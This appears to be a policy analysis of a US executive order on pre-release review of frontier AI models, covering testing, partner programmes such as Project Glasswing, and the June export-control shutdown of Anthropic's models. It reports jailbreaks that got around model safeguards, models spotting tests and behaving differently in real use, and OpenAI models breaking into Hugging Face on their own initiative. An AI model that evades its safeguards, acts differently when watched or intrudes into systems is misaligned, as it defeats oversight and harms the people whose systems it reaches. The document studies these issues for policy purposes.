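If investigators could break the safeguards of four leading products in 12 hours, 30 days is plenty of time to find holes of this kind. Fixing them is harder, because a developer that submits a nearly finished model has little time for repairs, and testers who find one hole can't assume there are no others. Safeguards also change after release. OpenAI later ran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often. Since an update can also weaken safeguards, one review before launch is a poor substitute for repeated tests. CAISI's agreements also cover tests after release, so they are better suited to repeated testing than the review window is.

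Some failures have nothing to do with the model. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on any of its contractors' 133 million conversations during the eleven months to April 2026. Testers who examined only the model and the public product would have missed this, because finding it required inspecting the company's operations.

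### Testing alignment

A model is aligned if it behaves as its developer intends, including in situations nobody tested. A model can have strong safeguards against malicious users and still do something harmful on its own initiative, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capability, so the review may include no alignment tests. There is also no standard alignment test that officials could adopt. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, said earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. Those methods would miss a serious mistake along the way.

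Rare misbehaviour is very hard to rule out by testing. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each task, the chance that testers see nothing wrong in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, then, testers can be fairly confident only that the model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave in up to 1,000 of them.

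The calculation assumes that models behave in tests as they do in real use, and they may not. Models are getting better at spotting the artificial data and contrived obstacles that give a test away, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are some help in choosing between two models, but they are a poor guide to how often either will misbehave. Anthropic acknowledged in the limitations section of its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

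Because tests are unreliable here, developers also rely on what they observe during training and everyday use. The *Risk Report* used such evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

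Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for redactions. For a second review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from AI that automates AI research were low as of July. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

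METR did this kind of work at several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered four weeks and assessed the AI agents they use internally. Government reviewers could attempt something similar in 30 days if a developer opened its records to them. They would have to request those records separately, because the order provides only for access to the model.

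## How trusted partners are chosen and what early access does

Trusted partners get the model before the public so that they can use it to find and fix flaws in their software. This head start helps only if they fix the flaws before attackers get the model or a similar one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up its own partner stage two months before the order. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

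The partners could scan their own products and open-source software for flaws and test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They were to share their findings with each other as far as they could.

The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

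By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check the total, because Anthropic is withholding most details until users have installed the fixes. The evidence is better for open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were of high or critical severity. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, their total is probably too high.

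On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and many suppliers whose software other organisations depend on.

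In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a programme that security professionals can apply to. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, as still limited to a small set of vetted organisations. For these models, early access has so far not been followed by general release.

### How much a head start is worth

An invented example shows the trade-off in choosing how long the partner stage should last. Suppose that partners know of 1,000 flaws and repair 5% of the remaining ones each day. Suppose also that there are 100 partners, each with a 0.01% chance per day of leaking access to an attacker, independently of the others. After *t* days:

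flaws remaining = 1,000 × 0.95^t

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.9999^(100 × t)

After 14 days, about 488 flaws remain and the chance of a leak is about 13%. After 30 days, 215 flaws remain and the chance is 26%. Partners fix 512 flaws in the first 14 days but only 273 in the next 16, while the risk of a leak keeps rising at almost the same pace. With 200 partners, the chance of a leak within 30 days would be about 45%, so any partner added should be one that repairs a lot of important software.

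A partner stage can be better than none even if the model leaks. If the developer would otherwise have released the same model to everyone on the first day, a leak on day 20 still leaves defenders better off. But partners often get a version with weaker safeguards than the public one, because the safeguards would block much of their work. A leak of that version could do more harm than an ordinary release.

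The assumed rate of 5% a day implies that a flaw takes 20 days to patch on average, which is roughly in line with the average of two weeks that Anthropic reported in May for serious flaws. However, Anthropic's two-week average presumably covers only flaws already patched, and maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic's public count of flaws in open-source software implies a much lower repair rate than the example. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). In those 164 days, known patches rose by 532, while unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. If the backlog grew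 steadily, maintainers repaired about 0.1% of it per day, one-fiftieth of the rate in the example. At that rate, 970 of the 1,000 flaws would remain after 30 days.

This rate is too pessimistic for partners that repair their own code. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Nobody had independently checked 3,225 of the reports, so some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Companies can patch much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a model that was already public to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But there are no figures on how many known flaws the Glasswing partners have left unrepaired, so their rate is unknown. Even after a flaw is patched, users who have not installed the patch remain exposed.

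A month is probably enough for a well-staffed company to fix the worst flaws in its own products, but it is too short for much of the open-source software those products are built on. The software industry usually keeps a new flaw confidential for 90 days, whereas the limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks.

There is less evidence on leaks, but the one well-known case is not encouraging. A small group on Discord, a chat service, got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address using information from an earlier leak. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported later in April that the group still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic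 said it was investigating and had found no effect on its core systems.

One case is not enough to estimate a daily rate, but it shows that the example leaves out an important route. The group gained access through one of the developer's own suppliers, not through a partner, so a shorter partner list would not have prevented it. The group got only access that Anthropic could withdraw, not a copy of the model.

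Even without a leak, the head start ends when a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. For the flaws that take longest to repair, a rival's release is likely to be a more important limit than a leak.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

If a hundred partners run the same model on the same open-source program, they will find many of the same flaws and may all report them to the same overworked volunteer. Section 2(d) of the order addresses this by directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws, checks the findings and helps decide which to repair first. The administration announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon,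 the Department of Homeland Security and CISA (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then open a case in VINCE, the system CISA already uses to coordinate with software makers. CISA says that Gold Eagle supplements companies' own work on flaws.

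In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Their assessment seems right given the repair figures. Sorting reports saves maintainers time, but somebody still has to write, test and install each patch.

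Companies may also hesitate to take part. The Treasury has promised banks that their scan results will stay private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse that shares findings across government. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was not knowing who would get the data or what they could use it for. The concern is reasonable, because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief, and the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult in forming the clearinghouse, itself breaks into foreign systems. Participation is voluntary, so companies that don't trust these arrangements can keep their findings to themselves.

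### Who chooses the partners

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself, but section 3(b)(iii) of the order gives the government a say in who is chosen. Early access should protect infrastructure and "promote secure innovation", according to the White House text. That phrase is broad enough to cover companies that run no infrastructure. The order does not set qualifications for partners or specify what happens if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

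Developers may not have the final say over who their partners are, even though the scheme is voluntary. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in July that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate if officials approve the partners but not the eventual release.

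De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The expansion Anthropic announced in June would have given Glasswing alone about 200 members, though the two figures may count different things. Anthropic has also said that, after a suspension in June, it restored Mythos 5 only for "a set of US organizations" that the government had approved. The approved group may therefore be smaller and more American than the one Anthropic would have chosen.

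Foreign governments don't know whether they qualify as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this was still unclear when officials briefed companies in August. A month earlier, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) had concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

Security is one reason to include allies. An American partner that repairs a flaw in Linux helps users everywhere, but it can't repair the private systems of a French bank or a Korean power company. Attackers can also reach American companies through their foreign suppliers. But every foreign partner adds some risk of a leak, and US officials have less control over how its access is used. These risks are a reason to require strict security from foreign partners, though hardly a reason to exclude all of them.

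*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that excluding other countries would push them to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. A British group that includes the arms company BAE Systems has already announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If more countries build their own, the US government will have less say over who gets powerful models.

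### Favouritism and exclusion

Early access also gives partners a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so rivals outside Glasswing had to compete without a model that those two companies were using every day. A regional bank likewise had to wait for access while JPMorganChase searched its own systems for flaws. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the government in effect picks which companies win when it selects partners, although Wiles had said in the spring that the administration did not pick winners.

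The advantage would be easier to defend if it went to the organisations that can do the most for public security, but the public can't tell whether it does when the list is secret. The Center for American Progress gave a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the order's wording would not clearly rule it out, and outsiders might never find out.

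De Mooy expects researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups to be left out because they have no standing to negotiate. Part of the problem for researchers is that independent evaluators want early access to test whether a model is safe, which is not one of the order's reasons for having partners. RUSI adds that there is no agreed definition of adequate access even for evaluators who get in, and that some security researchers are unsure what kind of access they have received. Anthropic said in June that it would prioritize safety testers, along with infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, when it next expanded Glasswing.

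Small infrastructure operators are a harder case because they are often easy targets but poorly equipped to keep access to a dangerous model secure. Under Section 2(c)(iii) of the order, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But a rural hospital doesn't write most of its software, so it may gain more if its suppliers are partners and somebody helps it install their patches. Anthropic's decision to add so many suppliers in June therefore makes sense.

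### Published criteria and other remedies

The most detailed proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), a memo published in October. It recommends that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, take public comments and then publish criteria based on what a partner would do with the model. The memo suggests four:

- The organisation has made a significant contribution to a critical infrastructure sector and can name a specific use for early access.
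- It can keep its access to the model secure.
- Its commercial advantage is in proportion to the benefit for infrastructure security.
- It accepts responsibility for overseeing and logging its use.

Being a customer of the developer would neither disqualify an organisation nor be a reason to choose it. Partners would be re-evaluated periodically. The Federation estimates that the criteria would cost $2.5 million to write and less than $1 million a year to maintain.

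The memo cites an earlier mistake by CISA, which set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to work with companies on security but never published clear criteria for membership. The first members were mostly very large technology and telecommunications companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Verizon. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to be more open about who could join and how.

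Published criteria would help smaller infrastructure companies most, since they could see whether they qualify and what they need to improve. The third criterion would be difficult to apply, because nobody can measure commercial advantage very precisely before a partner has used the model. Independent researchers would also gain little from the memo, since they may have no infrastructure role. They would need their own category, with testing as a recognised purpose.

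Publishing the selection criteria would expose favouritism only if the government or the developer also published the list of partners. Naming large companies can't be prohibitively risky, because Anthropic named its launch partners in April, though officials might object that the names would show attackers where to look for access. Small utilities could remain anonymous, and the list could give only their number and sector.

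Anthropic suggested a different solution when it launched Glasswing. It wrote that an independent body of companies and public agencies might be the best place for this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could choose partners for several developers by the same rules, which would make it harder for developers to favour their customers or for officials to favour their friends. But it would need to be independent enough of the government to reject a partner that the White House wanted.

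## How the review was enforced in 2026

Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that declines a review or ignores its result. Yet ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks after that OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. Both cases came before the agencies had finished the August framework, so they are weak evidence of how the final scheme works, but they are the best available so far on what officials will do when they object to a release.

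### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The US government was already familiar with Fable 5 when it directed Anthropic to suspend access. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch, it had worked with the government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with the company spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the planned release several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic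 itself said the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

But the administration and Anthropic had already fallen out over Mythos's partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when officials asked. Even so, before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls, which require a government licence before technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

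On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had already told Anthropic about the problem. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

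Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed export controls with immediate effect, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline. Officials therefore set the 90-minute deadline by telephone before any formal order existed, although some accounts describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order.

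Reuters saw a copy of the letter and described it in a report carried by Dawn. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic would need a licence to export them anywhere or to give any foreign national access, and would face "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Lutnick relied on a power in a 2018 law on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other specialists doubted that the law covers models that customers reach only over the internet.

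Legally, Americans could have kept using both models. But the department treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so the ban also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans as well. The telephone call supports that view, because officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether.

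### What each side says happened

Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote on X that weekend that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

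Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. The complaint is odd because the order places no duties on developers and Anthropic had let the government test the model before release.

Suspicion of China may also have mattered. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. It was unclear what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject in their conversations.

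According to Anthropic, the weakness was narrow and exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to deal with the problem. Anthropic later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models for weaknesses like this one would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statute with a fair and transparent process.

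Many security experts took Anthropic's side. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross an open letter asking them to lift the order (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). More than 80 people signed it at first, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They feared that the government would discourage American companies from building tools that help defenders find and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and called the government's response "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day.

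The experts aren't entirely neutral, because people who defend networks want access to the best tools, and Anthropic showed Moussouris the report. But the government has not published technical evidence that contradicts them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI was responsible for assessment. If officials evaluated the weakness that Jassy reported, they had about a day to do it. Anthropic says that CAISI has since tested both the original and improved safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong.

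The order is therefore hard to justify by the weakness alone. Good evidence that hostile users were reaching the model would strengthen the case, but officials have published none.

### The terms for restoring access

Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again; these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained under the controls. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department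 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. He wrote in the letter, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". According to the Atlantic Council, the terms also required Anthropic to coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and keep Mythos 5 with approved US organisations. BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated these terms privately, so other developers could not learn much from them.

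In its own published account, Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

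Anthropic was already giving the government early access before June, but it then promised to do so in a settlement with a department that had just shut down Anthropic's best product. It is unclear whether Lutnick would restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same. A shared scale would not have settled the argument about Chinese access, but it would have given both sides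 something more definite to discuss on 12 June than whether the company was taking the matter seriously.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic shutdown. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked it to release the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the offices asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was now the normal treatment for "models of that caliber" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

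Altman told employees in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information). OpenAI's public wording was milder in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its 26 June announcement of the limited preview, which described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". (Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.) OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). About 20 customers had approval at the start, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

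OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, defenders and foreign partners that needed them. It had agreed to the process because it thought a limited preview was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman's objection was narrower. Extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", he wrote on X, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

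During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday. Mitchell's 8 July story also quoted a White House official who denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

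The preview lasted 13 days, but the government may not have caused all of that delay. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch anyway. The partner restriction is easier to attribute to the government, since OpenAI said it was acting on a government request. OpenAI assessed that Sol had not reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

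### Releases since August

While the agencies were writing the framework, the government and the leading developers were discussing "voluntary standards" for cybersecurity. A developer that met these standards could reasonably expect officials not to object to a release, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026). This would have spared developers another surprise like the one in June. It is hard to tell whether the finished framework has done so, because neither it nor CAISI's assessments of American models are public.

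On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's Critical level. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Members of its Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's strongest hacking capabilities. That group included the US government, according to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

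A developer can give the government access to a model without waiting for its opinion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes extensive internal and external testing of Astra, but neither it nor Axios' report on the launch mentions a review under the executive order. It is therefore unclear whether officials formally reviewed Astra, how long any review took, and whether they asked for changes.

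It is unclear whether officials had become less strict by the time of Astra's release. Astra went from partners to paying customers in only days, while GPT-5.6 took almost two weeks, even though Astra was much better at hacking. But under the order the government gets a model before the partners do, so officials may have finished with Astra before 3 September. VandeHei's report that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew makes a quiet review more plausible. Astra's safeguards may also have reassured officials, since the public version refuses to write even a demonstration attack.

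Even less is known about Google's Gemini 4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, including whether the government reviewed them. Their releases aren't evidence that the framework works smoothly or that officials have lost interest, because a launch without a public dispute could follow a quick approval, weeks of private bargaining or no review.

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

The White House calls the system voluntary, mainly because the text of the order rules out mandatory licensing. Its officials insist that testing and meetings with government experts are also voluntary. OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was voluntary in the sense that nobody sent OpenAI a legal order. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models, so it had good reason to think that refusing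 would hurt the company.

Others call the system de facto licensing. Transformer argued that the government had shown it could and would force a model it considered too dangerous off the market. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the GPT-5.6 case was decisive because it settled whether officials had merely singled out Anthropic. A person familiar with the June order gave Axios another reason: "Companies will not screw with the White House." Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the system a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers.

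Officials' own remarks support this description and are hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that no permission is necessary. One official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote on X that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

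A third group emphasizes that officials were improvising. Axios repeatedly called the regime "ad hoc". Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Representative Lori Trahan criticized how OpenAI's customers were chosen: "No law. No process. No oversight." The Atlantic Council wanted the Commerce Department to publish what would trigger a restriction, how much notice a company would get and how it could appeal.

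Officials can decide case by case and still operate a de facto licensing system if developers cannot release models without their approval. In June and July, officials decided case by case on models at about Mythos's level, and developers needed their approval in practice. Anthropic turned down a request to withdraw a model, and export controls followed within hours. OpenAI accepted the request it received and waited until officials were satisfied. Two cases are a small sample, and OpenAI might have chosen a limited preview anyway, as it had with GPT-5.5-Cyber. But the review was much less voluntary for these two companies than the text of the order implied.

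The system also gave developers less protection after approval than ordinary licensing does. A licence normally lets its holder sell the product until the authority revokes the licence through a known procedure. If Anthropic is right that the government explicitly approved Fable 5, that approval protected the model for three days.

The case for calling the system de facto licensing has been weaker since August, because it is unclear whether OpenAI waited for approval before releasing Astra. The threat Kessler described probably still influences developers, since the June order showed how quickly the department can act. The best evidence against de facto licensing would be a developer releasing a model at this level over officials' objections without consequences.

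## The legal basis and how a decision can be challenged

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. A president can use one to have the NSA build a test, but not to impose duties on a private company, unless a statute or the Constitution grants that power. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) similarly argued that Trump had no power of his own to override state AI laws, which his December 2025 order targeted.

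Executive Order 14409 cites no particular statute. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicted that courts would immediately block any mandatory permit system without plausible statutory backing, and that even a Supreme Court majority aligned with Trump would not rush to approve one. Officials need much less authority to examine a model that a developer freely offers them, though legal difficulty starts when a developer refuses. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, overlooked how little authority a voluntary review needs when he complained that the government had set up the process without "legal authority of any kind".

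### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause applies only to section 3, not to the rest of the order.

"This section" means section 3, so the clause does not affect powers that agencies get from elsewhere. It prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority to require licences, which an order could not have given them anyway, but it does not forbid licensing. Section 5(a) preserves the authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which required Anthropic to get an export licence for two models, was therefore compatible with the order Trump had signed ten days earlier.

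Developers can't enforce the clause either, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the developer would have to sue under a statute, a contract or the Constitution. Trump or a successor could also delete section 3(c) with another order.

A lawsuit against the order itself would probably be dismissed for lack of standing. In August 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed several states' challenge to Trump's directives on postal ballots. According to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), the majority found that the states had no standing because the disputed sections neither required nor forbade anything of anyone outside the executive branch. On paper, section 3 also binds only the executive branch. A developer would have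 to wait until officials used a backstop power against it, then challenge that action.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the only backstop power the government has used to force a model off the market. It lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology. The Act includes a statement of policy that officials should impose controls only after considering the effect on the American economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires.

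In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on the part of the act on emerging technologies. To use it, agencies must first identify a technology as "essential to the national security of the United States". They must consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must include a period for public comment. The department can then impose interim controls, for instance by telling one company it needs a licence.

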